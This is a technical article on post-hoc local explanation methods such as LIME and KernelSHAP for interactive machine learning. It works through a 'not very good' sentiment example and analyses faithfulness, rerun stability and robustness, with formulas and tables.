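# Faithfulness and Stability of Post-hoc Local Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning

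## Local explanations and learning with a person in the loop

A post-hoc local explanation is an account of why a trained machine learning model gave its output on one particular input. A separate program produces it after training. For an email filter, it might be a short list of the words that pushed a message towards "spam". In interactive machine learning, people shape a model as it trains, and they can use these explanations to correct it. If the list includes words that shouldn't matter, a person can point them out and the system can retrain on the correction, but this only helps if the filter actually relied on those words.

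The models discussed here do supervised prediction. A developer collects examples with known answers, or labels (such as emails marked as spam or not), and a training procedure adjusts the model until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. The trained model, or predictor, takes an input and returns a label or a probability for each label. Someone has black-box access to a predictor if they can give it inputs and see its outputs but can't use its inner workings. The owner may be keeping those private, or they may consist of millions of numbers that mean nothing to a reader. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) argued in *Why Should I Trust You?* that an explanation method should need only black-box access, because it would then work on any predictor, including kinds not yet invented.

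### The interactive loop

Unlabelled data is often plentiful, but labelling it takes a person's time. Active learning aims to reduce the number of labels needed. The program starts with a few labelled examples and a large unlabelled pool, picks the item whose label looks most informative (often one on which the predictor is uncertain), asks a person to label it, and retrains the predictor. Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, objected that the person labels item after item without seeing what the predictor has learned or what her last answer changed. Showing her the predictions doesn't fix this, since the program selects items on which the predictor is likely to be wrong.

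Their alternative, explanatory interactive learning, attaches an explanation to each query. One round goes like this:

1. The program picks an item from the pool.
2. The current predictor assigns it a label.
3. An explanation method lists the components of the item (words, table columns, image regions) that carried the prediction.
4. The user corrects the label, the explanation, both or neither.
5. The program adds the reply to its training data, retrains the predictor and goes back to the first step.

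Some systems retrain less often. In *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025) describe one in which the user works through a batch of items in a "debugging session" before the predictor changes.

Explanations give the user a way to handle predictions that are right for the wrong reasons. Ordinary active learning lets users correct a wrong label, but gives them no way to object when the label is right and the explanation lists components that should not be there. In Teso and Kersting's scheme, the user makes an explanation correction by marking those components as irrelevant.

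The standard example of this case comes from Ribeiro and colleagues, who trained a simple classifier on 20 photographs hand-picked so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" wherever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's colour or pose. Snow is a confounder here, a feature that correlates with the label in the training data but not where people will use the model. The researchers showed 27 graduate students ten predictions, including a husky in snow that the classifier had labelled a wolf. At first, 10 of the 27 trusted the classifier to work in the real world, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might use. After seeing the same pictures with explanations, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The same students answered both times, so part of the change may come from seeing the pictures twice.

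Ordinary testing can miss a confounder completely, because the test data usually comes from the same source as the training data. In the same paper, a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" scored 94.0% on held-out posts and 57.3% on web pages about the same two subjects. The researchers knew that the explanation pointing to snow was correct for the husky classifier because they had planted the fault themselves, but a user of an ordinary system can't check an explanation this way.

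### Kinds of explanation

Sokol and Flach (2020), in *Explainability Fact Sheets*, distinguish post-hoc explanations, which come from a separate program, from "ante-hoc" or built-in ones, where the same model does the predicting and the explaining. The weights of a linear regression are an example of a built-in explanation. Sokol and Flach hold that there is no need to measure how truthful such an explanation is, since it comes from the same algorithm as the prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs to be verified. Their example is attention, a set of weights inside many language networks that researchers had read as explanations until later work cast doubt on that reading. Sokol and Flach's position is hard to fault for a linear regression, but Jacovi and Goldberg's seems safer for a large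 network with one readable part.

Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers one prediction, a global one covers the whole model, and Sokol and Flach put explanations of a subgroup in between. A local explanation doesn't automatically generalise. For example, the word "refund" might determine how the filter classifies one email but have almost no effect on how it classifies the rest.

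### Faithfulness and its neighbours

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation correctly describes what the predictor's output depends on. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that it should be judged by degree because every method would fail a yes-or-no standard. An explanation is an approximation, so it loses information and will be wrong on some inputs.

Agreeing on a definition of faithfulness doesn't settle how to test for it. Suppose a review contains both "superb" and "wonderful", either of which is enough for a positive prediction, and the explanation lists only "superb". The model still predicts positive when given only that word, so the explanation passes a test called sufficiency. But the prediction also stays positive when that word is deleted, so the explanation fails another test, called comprehensiveness. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria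 for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that these two tests can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They trace the conflict to choices that the general definition leaves open, such as which altered inputs to compare. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, offer a more practical test, based on whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. They applied it to 18 language models that explained their own answers, using other language models as observers. The observers made 11% to 37% fewer errors when they read the explanations.

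Local fidelity is narrower than faithfulness and easier to measure. Many post-hoc methods fit a surrogate, a simple formula that approximates the predictor near one input. Local fidelity is how closely the surrogate's outputs match the predictor's on a stated neighbourhood of that input. A surrogate can have high fidelity and still give a false explanation. If two table columns hold identical values in every altered copy of the input, a surrogate that gives weight to the first column fits exactly as well as one that gives the same weight to the second, even though the predictor uses only one of them.

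Rerun stability is how well explanations of the same input and the same predictor agree when they are computed with different random samples. *Statistical stability indices for LIME* (2020) defines it for LIME, the method behind the husky explanations, which draws a new random sample each time it runs. *S-LIME* (2021) reports running LIME 100 times on one case from a breast cancer dataset, asking for the five most important features each time. Even the top three came out in different orders. A doctor shown any one of those lists might have found it sensible, so an explanation can be plausible without being stable.

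Input robustness concerns nearly identical inputs, which should get similar explanations. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, measure it by the largest change in the explanation relative to the change in the input. Writing $e(x)$ for the list of attributions (the numbers that the explanation assigns to the components of $x$), they estimate

$$\hat{L}(x)=\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\epsilon}\frac{\|e(x)-e(x')\|}{\|x-x'\|}$$

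where $\epsilon$ sets how far away the comparison inputs may lie. A large value means poor robustness. In one example they searched for the worst nearby copy of a photograph of a bull mastiff. The two pictures looked the same to the eye and the predictor gave the breed a probability of 0.7308 on one and 0.7307 on the other, yet the explanations differed markedly. The method in that example computes gradients and draws no random sample, so each picture would get the same explanation on every run: full rerun stability, very little input robustness. LIME for tables can show the same split when it sorts values into bins. With enough samples, as *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (2022) points out, two inputs in the same bins get identical explanations, while two arbitrarily close inputs can get completely different ones.

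An explanation method that returned the same list for every input would be perfectly stable and robust, but useless. A method can also be accurate without being robust. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) compared three explanation methods on two kinds of predictor simple enough that the correct explanation was known. LIME came closest to the correct explanation but was the least robust of the three. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola themselves doubt that robustness is always desirable. If the predictor responds to background noise, someone debugging it probably wants the explanation to include the noise. Users in an interactive loop are debugging, so an accurate explanation that lacks robustness should be more useful to them than a robust one that hides the fault.

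Plausibility is how reasonable an explanation looks to a person. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate plausibility without faithfulness with a text generator that is trained on human-written explanations and attached to a predictor. It produces convincing reasons, but they may not be the predictor's. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, found something similar when they trained some image classifiers with a penalty for explanations that extended outside the object in the picture. Agreement with the object's outline rose by up to 14 percentage points on average, but accuracy rose by at most 1.6 points, and better agreement didn't reliably improve faithfulness. The husky example shows the reverse, because the classifier did rely on snow to call the animal a wolf, even though that is an absurd reason.

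Researchers use these words loosely. Dembinsky and colleagues treat "faithfulness" and "fidelity" as synonyms. Sokol and Flach call explanations "stable" when they agree across reruns and "consistent" when they agree across similar inputs.

### Trust and reliance

Trust is a person's belief that the predictor will do its job, while reliance is acting on its output. Pesenti and colleagues studied both in a task where people checked boxes that a supposed classifier had placed around faces. They used a questionnaire to measure trust and the overlap between the classifier's box and the participant's final box to measure reliance. They measured the two separately because what people report about themselves is often a poor guide to what they do.

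Trust is calibrated when it matches how well the predictor performs, so more trust is not always better. In the husky experiment, the number of students who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, which was an improvement because the classifier was bad. People can also misjudge when to rely on a predictor, either by accepting wrong outputs or by overriding right ones.

Explanations can help users decide when to rely on a predictor without being faithful to it. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the predictor is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to accept predictions that came with highlighted content words, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlighting had nothing to do with how the predictor worked. The same system would be harmful in an interactive loop, because a user who objected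 to the punctuation would be correcting a dependence that didn't exist and leaving the real cause of the error unfixed.

### EluciDebug and the move to black boxes

The first system to build explanations into the loop largely avoided this problem. Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015), in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, proposed that a system should explain each prediction to its user, who then explains any correction back. Their prototype, EluciDebug, looked like an email program and sorted messages into two folders, hockey and baseball. Its predictor was a multinomial Naive Bayes model, which scores a folder $c$ for a message $d$ as

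$$\Pr(c\mid d)\propto \Pr(c)\prod_n \Pr(w_n\mid c)^{f_n}$$

where $\Pr(c)$ is the folder's share of the training messages, $\Pr(w_n\mid c)$ is how common word $n$ is in that folder, and $f_n$ is how often the word occurs in the message. EluciDebug displayed these same quantities. A bar chart showed the folder sizes, and a word cloud drew each word larger the more it favoured one folder over the other. In a separate panel users could drag a word's bar up or down, which changed its weight in the model directly.

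Three of the principles behind this design matter most for what follows. Explanations should be sound, so they don't describe the model as simpler than it is. They should also be complete, so they include everything important that the model uses. And the system should always honour user feedback, because people stop giving corrections when they see them ignored. Kulesza and colleagues balanced soundness and completeness against the need to avoid overwhelming the user.

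The researchers tested the prototype on 77 people with little or no programming experience, who had 30 minutes to improve a classifier that started with ten labelled messages. The 40 who had the explanations and word controls scored 52% higher on a test of how the classifier worked than the 37 who could only label messages. Their classifiers were also more accurate when each used the small set of words it had worked with during the session (0.85 against 0.77 on the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1). When the researchers retrained the classifiers on every word in the labelled messages, the label-only group's classifiers scored higher, 0.94 against 0.87. That group had labelled almost four times as many messages. Faithful explanations also didn't guarantee understanding. The group with explanations averaged 1.8 points out of 8 on the questions about folder size, which the display showed correctly.

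Whether EluciDebug's explanations matched its predictor was rarely a question, because the display and the prediction used the same numbers. Ribeiro and colleagues noted a related limitation, that EluciDebug worked on a model that was already interpretable. Teso and Kersting extended the loop to arbitrary classifiers by using LIME for the explanations, but this made it harder to guarantee that explanations were sound and that feedback was honoured. Their program, CAIPI, had no bar for the user to drag, so it turned each correction into extra training examples and retrained the classifier on them. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) reviewed the methods that followed and found no general one that satisfied all of Kulesza's principles. Kulesza and colleagues had already warned that explaining a neural network as if it were a decision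 tree makes the explanation less sound because it describes a different model, and LIME deliberately makes this kind of substitution for each input it explains.

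## How LIME builds an explanation

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, approximates the predictor with a weighted sum that only has to be accurate near one input. It makes thousands of altered copies of that input, runs the predictor on each, and finds the weighted sum that best reproduces the outputs, using its weights as the explanation. In *Which LIME should I trust?*, a survey covering only modified versions of LIME, Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025) counted over 21,000 papers citing the original method.

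### The four steps

LIME begins by splitting the input $x$ into $d$ components, such as words. These can differ from the features the predictor uses. A text classifier might turn each word into hundreds of numbers, but a user couldn't interpret those numbers, so LIME explains the prediction in terms of the words.

Next, LIME draws a mask $z=(z_1,\dots,z_d)$, with a one for each component to keep and a zero for each component to remove or replace. It builds the corresponding altered copy, $h(z)$, and records the predictor's output on that copy, $f(h(z))$. The output has to be a number, so for a classifier, $f$ is usually the probability of one label, and Ribeiro and colleagues explain each label separately. LIME repeats these steps until it has $N$ masks and their outputs.

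The third step gives each copy a weight according to how close it is to the original:

$$\pi(z)=\exp\left(-\frac{D(\mathbf{1},z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $\mathbf{1}$ is the mask of all ones, which leaves the input unchanged, and $D$ is a distance between two masks. The function $\pi$ is an exponential kernel with width $\sigma$. The original input has weight 1, a copy at distance $\sigma$ has weight 0.37, and a copy at distance $2\sigma$ has weight 0.02.

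In the last step, LIME fits the surrogate

$$g(z)=w_0+w_1z_1+\dots+w_dz_d$$

by choosing the numbers $w_0,\dots,w_d$ that minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\pi(z^{(i)})\,\bigl(f(h(z^{(i)}))-g(z^{(i)})\bigr)^2$$

with at most $k$ of $w_1,\dots,w_d$ different from zero. The superscript $(i)$ marks the $i$-th mask. The large bracket is the surrogate's error on that copy, and the kernel makes errors on nearby copies count for more. The intercept $w_0$ is the surrogate's output when every component is gone. Each $w_j$ is the attribution of component $j$, the amount by which the surrogate's output rises when that component is present. The limit $k$ keeps the explanation short enough to read.

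Finding the best $k$ components exactly is too slow, so Ribeiro and colleagues run a Lasso regression, whose penalty pushes weak weights to exactly zero, until it has picked $k$ components, and then fit weighted least squares to those alone. According to the LIME documentation, the software package instead defaults to adding components one at a time if the limit is six or fewer, and otherwise fits all of them and keeps the ones with the largest weights. The package's final fit is a ridge regression, which adds a penalty $\lambda\sum_j w_j^2$ to the sum above. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, point out that the default $\lambda=1$ is tiny compared with a sum over 5,000 copies, so the result is normally close to plain least squares.

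The user then sees coloured words, a bar chart or highlighted patches. A positive attribution means that the component pushes the output towards the label being explained. Teso and Kersting's CAIPI always explains the predicted label. For text and tables, the LIME package explains label number 1 unless the programmer specifies another. With two labels, switching from one to the other flips every sign, so a reader who has the wrong label in mind will misread the direction of every attribution.

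### A worked example: "not very good"

Suppose a classifier gives short reviews a positivity score between 0 and 1, and someone wants to know why "not very good" scores 0.2. The score depends only on the words "not" and "good", so "very" has no effect. It is 0.2 when both words appear, 0.9 when "good" appears without "not", and 0.5 when "good" is absent.

Three components give only $2^3=8$ masks, so each can be used once without random sampling. Here, all the masks have equal weight and there is no limit on $k$.

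| not | very | good | Text the predictor receives | Predictor | Surrogate | Predictor minus surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | not very good | 0.2 | 0.375 | −0.175 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | not good | 0.2 | 0.375 | −0.175 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | very good | 0.9 | 0.725 | +0.175 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | good | 0.9 | 0.725 | +0.175 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | not very | 0.5 | 0.325 | +0.175 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | not | 0.5 | 0.325 | +0.175 |
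| 0 | 1 | 0 | very | 0.5 | 0.675 | −0.175 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | (empty) | 0.5 | 0.675 | −0.175 |

Each word is present in half of the masks, in every combination with the other two, so its least-squares weight is the average output with the word minus the average output without it. In *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, Garreau and Mardaoui (2021) derive an equivalent rule for LIME on images when the kernel is so wide that all copies count equally.

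- For "not", the averages are 0.35 with the word and 0.70 without it, so the attribution is −0.35.
- For "very", both averages are 0.525, so the attribution is 0.
- For "good", they are 0.55 and 0.50, so the attribution is +0.05.

The surrogate has to have the same overall average as the predictor, which is 0.525. Each word is present half the time, so the intercept is $0.525-\tfrac12(-0.35+0+0.05)=0.675$, and the surrogate is

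$$g(z)=0.675-0.35\,z_{\text{not}}+0\,z_{\text{very}}+0.05\,z_{\text{good}}$$

For the full text it returns 0.375, where the predictor returns 0.2.

On screen, this would be a long negative bar for "not" and a barely visible positive one for "good". The bar for "good" is hard to interpret because +0.05 is the average of two opposite effects. Adding "good" raises the score by 0.4 if "not" is absent and lowers it by 0.3 if "not" is present. A weighted sum of single words cannot express this combination. With one extra term for "not" and "good" together, the formula $0.5+0.4\,z_{\text{good}}-0.7\,z_{\text{not}}z_{\text{good}}$ would match all eight rows exactly.

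A user could spot signs of this in two numbers that the LIME package returns. One is the surrogate's output on the original input, which is 0.375 here. The other is $R^2$, the share of the variation in the predictor's outputs that the surrogate reproduces. It is about 0.5 here and would be 1 for a perfect fit. Ribeiro and colleagues suggested showing users an estimate of this kind, but the package's ordinary list output contains only the components and their weights, so users see these numbers only if a developer chooses to show them.

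### Text

The eight-mask fit simplifies what the package does with a real text. By default, each distinct word is one component, and removing it deletes every occurrence. If the predictor depends on word order, the programmer can treat each position as a separate component, and the package then replaces each removed word with a placeholder.

The masks are also not equally likely. As Mardaoui and Garreau describe, the package first picks how many words to remove, with every number from 1 to $d$ equally likely, and then picks which ones. It measures distance by the angle between the mask and the mask of all ones (cosine distance), which for a copy missing $s$ words comes to

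$$D(\mathbf{1},z)=1-\sqrt{\frac{d-s}{d}}$$

A copy's weight depends on how many words are missing, not on which ones. The default width $\sigma$ is 25, but the package multiplies the distance by 100, so the effective width is 0.25. The package also divides by $2\sigma^2$, where the original formula divides by $\sigma^2$.

For "not very good", these settings give the original a weight of 1, a copy missing one word 0.76, a copy missing two words 0.24, and the empty text 0.0003. Out of 5,000 copies, about 1,667 are empty and add almost no weight, and the original appears once. Nearly all the weight therefore comes from the six versions missing one or two words. With enough samples, the fit to those versions gives −0.41 for "not", +0.12 for "very" and −0.01 for "good".

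The predictor ignores "very", yet the word now has the second-largest attribution. Among the two-word copies, "not good" scores 0.2, "not very" 0.5 and "very good" 0.9. The copy without "very" scores lowest, so the fit gives "very" a positive weight. Comparing that copy with the original, which also scores 0.2, would show that deleting "very" changed nothing, but the original is only one of 5,000 samples. A three-word text is an unfavourable case for LIME. Mardaoui and Garreau studied documents of a few dozen distinct words and proved that, for simple decision trees and linear models, LIME gives large weights to the words that decide the output.

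Deleting a word can also change the numbers that represent all the remaining words, because many text classifiers rescale a document's vector of word frequencies to a fixed length.

### Tables

With a table, LIME has to decide what it means to keep or remove a number. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, lay out the default for numerical columns:

1. The package divides each column into four bins, so that each bin holds a quarter of a reference dataset (usually the training data).
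2. For every altered row, it picks one of the four bins at random in each column.
3. It draws a value inside that bin from a truncated bell curve, using the mean and spread of the data there.
4. It puts a one in the mask wherever the chosen bin is the one that contains the original value.

The explanation then has entries like "age between 28 and 37: +0.12". A component counts as kept if its new value is in the same bin as the original, so an age of 30 could become 36 and count as kept, while an age of 38 would count as removed. Each of these components is kept in only a quarter of the copies. For a categorical column, the package draws a category according to how common it is in the data and puts a one in the mask if that category matches the original.

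The LIME package samples each column separately, even if the columns are closely related in real data. It might generate a 19-year-old with 30 years of work experience. The training data would contain nobody like that, so the predictor's output for this case may have little to do with its predictions for real people, but LIME still uses that output to fit its local model.

For tables, the package uses the Euclidean distance between masks, and the square of this distance is the number of columns whose bin has changed. The default width is $0.75\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the total number of columns. A row that differs from the original in every column therefore has weight $\exp(-d/(2\cdot0.75^2d))\approx0.41$, regardless of $d$. This is the lowest weight a row can have, compared with 1 for the original, so the explanation is only weakly local.

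Other implementations of LIME handle bins differently. Garreau and von Luxburg mention two packages for the R programming language. The localModel package chooses its bins specifically for the row being explained, while iml uses no bins. Two studies that both report using LIME may therefore have run quite different computations.

### Images

For a photograph, the package uses the quickshift algorithm to group neighbouring pixels of similar colour into patches called superpixels. It then makes 1,000 copies of the photograph. In each copy, every superpixel has an equal chance of being kept or filled with a replacement colour. The package again uses cosine distance, with a width of 0.25.

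LIME decides by coin flip whether to remove each superpixel, so a typical copy is missing about half of them. One photograph in Garreau and Mardaoui's paper has 72 superpixels. About 95% of its copies would be missing between 28 and 44, and a copy missing only two or three would practically never occur. The kernel can't correct this, because it can only reweight the copies that were sampled. In *GLIME*, Tan, Tian and Li (2023) treated images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, as vectors of pixel values. They found that the distance between LIME's copies and the original was about 0.7 times the length of the original vector, and they proposed sampling closer to the input.

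The replacement colour also affects the explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues turned missing superpixels grey, but the package fills each one with its own mean colour. Garreau and Mardaoui warn that an evenly coloured patch can then get an attribution near zero even if the prediction depends on it, because the fill barely changes the patch. In the husky example, a patch of smooth white snow would stay white, so the explanation could miss snow as the confounder.

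### The settings behind the display

A user who sees five highlighted patches or ten coloured words sees none of this. The defaults differ a good deal between the three kinds of data:

| Setting | Text | Tables | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component | distinct word | column, in quarter-of-the-data bins | quickshift superpixel |
| Replacement | nothing (deletion) | value from a randomly chosen bin | mean colour of the patch |
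| Distance | cosine, times 100 | Euclidean | cosine |
| Kernel width | 25 | $0.75\sqrt{d}$ | 0.25 |
| Number of copies | 5,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| Components shown | up to 10 | up to 10 | up to 5, positive only |

The choice of components limits what any explanation can express. Ribeiro and colleagues give the case of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". A list of image patches can't explain that label because no patch is responsible for it. The explanation also depends on where the boundaries between patches fall. *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (Schallner, Rabold and colleagues, 2019) ran LIME on biological images with four superpixel algorithms and found that the regions it marked as relevant varied strongly. Quickshift, the default, agreed least with the regions a human had marked and Compact-Watershed agreed most, though such agreement is only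 evidence of plausibility.

The effect of a kernel width depends on the distance used with it. Tan and colleagues analyse LIME with a width of 0.25 and Euclidean distance between masks. With these settings, a copy of a 20-patch image with one patch missing has a weight of about $10^{-7}$. With the LIME package's cosine distance and the same width, the weight is 0.995. Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose the width, and show a case where changing it flips the sign of an attribution.

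With more copies, the explanation varies less from run to run but takes longer, because each copy requires a query to the predictor. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues needed under 3 seconds to explain one prediction of a 1,000-tree random forest with 5,000 copies on a laptop, and about 10 minutes for one prediction of a large image network. Computers are faster now, but the delay still matters when a person is waiting for the next item, so developers may be tempted to use fewer copies and accept less stable explanations.

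In an interactive loop, the limit $k$ determines what the user can correct. A correction in CAIPI is a subset of the components with non-zero weight, so the user can't reject a component that didn't make the list. With $k=1$, a user reading the explanation for "not very good" would see "not" and couldn't object to "good". The image display hides negative patches by default, so the user also couldn't correct a patch that wrongly pushes against the label. Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on logistic regressions and decision trees that used at most 10 features for any input. They asked LIME for 10 features and found that it recovered over 90% of those the models really used, which shows how much a suitable $k$ can help. However, someone explaining an ordinary black box doesn't know how many components to ask for.

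Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every attribution method involves choices like these, and that a ranking or heatmap has meaning only relative to them. They propose a ten-item checklist of assumptions for studies to report. The checklist would help someone reading a paper, but a person correcting a classifier would need to see at least the replacement rule and the quality of the fit next to the explanation.

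### KernelSHAP

LIME is one of six methods that Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, found to have the same form, a base value plus one number per component. They asked what the numbers should be if the method has to meet three conditions:

- Local accuracy: for the original input, the base value and the attributions add up to the predictor's output.
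- Missingness: a component that is absent from the input gets zero.
- Consistency: if the predictor changes so that a component contributes at least as much as before, whatever else is present, its attribution doesn't fall.

The Shapley values are the only attributions that meet all three. They come from a 1953 method in game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. A word's Shapley value is the average change in the score when that word is added, taken over every possible order of adding the words one by one to an empty text. Adding "not" changes nothing in the half of the orders where it comes before "good", and lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.2 in the other half, so its Shapley value is −0.35. The value for "good" is the average of +0.4 and −0.3, which is +0.05, and the value for "very" is 0.

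Going through every order is too slow for more than a few components. Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's own regression gives the same answer if one drops the penalty and the limit $k$ and replaces the exponential kernel with

$$\pi(z)=\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|z|}\,|z|\,(d-|z|)}$$

where $|z|$ is the number of ones in the mask and $\binom{d}{|z|}$ is the number of masks with that many ones. This is KernelSHAP. For the empty mask and the full mask the formula divides by zero. Lundberg and Lee treat those weights as infinite, which forces the surrogate to match the predictor exactly in both places. *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) notes that other weightings of the same regression lead to recognisable values too, so the Shapley values are one choice among several.

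For "not very good", KernelSHAP has an intercept of 0.5 and returns 0.2 for the full text, as the predictor does. Its attributions are the same as in the equal-weight fit: −0.35, 0 and +0.05. KernelSHAP therefore removes the error on the original text, but the attribution for "good" is as hard to interpret as before. Matching the output on one input seems to be weak evidence that the individual attributions are informative.

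The two fits agree here because nothing in this predictor depends on more than two words. They differ for a predictor that returns 1 if all three words are present and 0 otherwise. Equal weights give each word 0.25, while KernelSHAP gives each a third. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) asked whether any reasonable kernel could replace the Shapley kernel, and found that LIME's exponential kernel divides non-linear effects quite differently.

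KernelSHAP is also less local than LIME. When the components are ten words, it gives a weight of 0.1 both to a mask that keeps one word and to a mask that removes one, which is 70 times the weight of a mask that keeps five. LIME would give the one-word text almost no weight because it is far from the original.

KernelSHAP also has the problem of replacement. Lundberg and Lee define the output for a missing component as the average output given the remaining components, but in practice they often simplify this by filling the gaps as if the components were independent. Sarpong and Commey point out that the two versions generally give different Shapley values when the components are related, as table columns usually are. KernelSHAP does avoid one of LIME's complications. Garreau and von Luxburg note that it uses no bins, so a number that is kept retains its exact value.

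### Gradients

If the input consists of continuous numbers, such as pixel values, one can skip masks and add random noise to the input. Let $\delta$ be a list of independent random numbers from a bell curve with mean 0 and spread $\tau$. Fit a weighted sum $w_0+w\cdot\delta$ to the outputs $f(x+\delta)$ by least squares, with equal weights and no penalty. With enough samples and a smooth predictor, the fitted weights are

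$$w=\frac{1}{\tau^2}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\delta\,f(x+\delta)\bigr]=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\nabla f(x+\delta)\bigr]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the noise and $\nabla f$ is the gradient, the list of slopes of the output with respect to each number in the input. The first equality is the usual least-squares solution, and the second is a standard identity for Gaussian noise. The right-hand side is an explanation method in its own right, called SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. As $\tau$ shrinks to zero, the copies close in on $x$ and the average becomes $\nabla f(x)$, the plain gradient explanation. Tan and colleagues present both as special cases of a framework that also contains LIME and KernelSHAP.

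The predictor $f(x)=x^3$ shows how the spread $\tau$ affects the fitted slope. At $x=0$ the gradient is 0, but the fitted slope is $3\tau^2$, which is 3 for a spread of 1 and 0.03 for a spread of 0.1. Each value is right for its own neighbourhood, and the predictor does not determine which neighbourhood the user should care about.

The middle expression in the formula depends only on the predictor's outputs, so it can be estimated with black-box access. Computing the gradient directly needs no sampling but requires access to the predictor's inner workings. For the text "not very good", there is no gradient with respect to the presence of "good", because a word can't be slightly present. A gradient method would have to work with the numbers the predictor uses to represent the word.

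## Why repeated runs give different explanations

Two runs of LIME on the same input give different explanations because they draw different altered copies. The calculation for "not very good" avoided this by using each of the eight masks once. A photograph with 20 patches has over a million masks and LIME tries 1,000 of them, so each run covers a different small part of the predictor's behaviour. The predictor usually gives the same output for the same copy, so it adds no randomness of its own.

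### Sampling error in the regression

Suppose LIME draws masks for "not very good" at random, with all eight equally likely. A run of 100 copies might contain "very good" nine times and "not very" sixteen times. The surrogate's output differs from the predictor's by 0.175 on every text, too high on some and too low on others. These errors balance when each text appears once, but only roughly in a random sample, so the fit shifts towards the texts drawn most often.

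The usual regression formula gives the size of this shift. With equal weights and no penalty, the standard error of an attribution (its typical distance from the value it would settle at with unlimited samples) is about

$$\mathrm{SE}(w_j)\approx\frac{r}{s_j\sqrt{N}}$$

where $r$ is the typical size of the surrogate's error, $s_j$ is the standard deviation of the ones and zeros for component $j$, and $N$ is the number of copies. Here $r=0.175$ and $s_j=0.5$, so the standard error is $0.35/\sqrt{N}$ for each of the three words.

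| | 100 copies | 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of each attribution | 0.035 | 0.011 |
| Runs in which "very" takes second place from "good" | 26% | 0.1% |
| Runs in which "good" gets a negative attribution | 8% | almost none |

The percentages are calculated as if the errors follow a bell curve. "Not" has an attribution of −0.35, ten standard errors from zero even with 100 copies, so it ranks first in every run. But "good" (+0.05) and "very" (0) are close enough that their order can change between runs. If the display has room for two words, about a quarter of users would see "very", which the predictor ignores, instead of "good".

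The formula also shows that the variation between runs comes from $r$. If the predictor were itself a weighted sum of words, $r$ would be zero and every run with enough distinct masks would return the same attributions. A surrogate that fits badly needs more copies before its attributions become stable, but they do become stable even if the fit stays poor. With a million copies, the standard error here is 0.00035, while $R^2$ is still about 0.5.

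Programmers often fix the random seed, the number that determines which copies the program draws. Every run then returns the same explanation, so the user can't tell that another seed could have produced a different one.

With more components, attributions are more likely to be close together. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, by Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), shows this on artificial data. When the true attributions all lie between 0 and 0.4, adding features brings them closer together, and fewer positions in the ranking stay reliable. *Statistical stability indices for LIME* reports a similar problem on credit data with 100 input variables. Many of the attributions were low and almost equal, and LIME couldn't separate the relevant variables from the irrelevant ones.

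### Measuring agreement between runs

To measure rerun stability, one runs the method several times on the same input and compares every pair of results. The simplest comparison is the Jaccard overlap between the two lists of top components, $A$ and $B$:

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

The Jaccard index is the number of components on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Disagreement lowers it more than readers might expect. For example, two lists of five that share four components score 4/6, or 0.67.

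In *Statistical stability indices for LIME*, Visani, Bagli and colleagues define two indices, both reported on a scale from 0 to 100. The Variables Stability Index (VSI) is the average number of shared components divided by the length of the list, so the same two lists score 80. The Coefficients Stability Index (CSI) puts a 95% confidence interval around each component's attribution in each run and counts how often two intervals for the same component overlap.

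Rank correlation compares the order of the components. Spearman's version, for $d$ components without ties, is

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_j \delta_j^2}{d(d^2-1)}$$

where $\delta_j$ is the difference between component $j$'s positions in the two runs. It is 1 for identical orders, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones.

These measures can give quite different impressions of the same runs. For "not very good", the expected values are:

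| Measure | 100 copies | 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard overlap, top two words | 0.74 | 0.998 |
| VSI, top two words | 81 | 99.9 |
| Spearman correlation, all three words | 0.87 | 0.999 |
| CSI, all three words | 99 | 99 |

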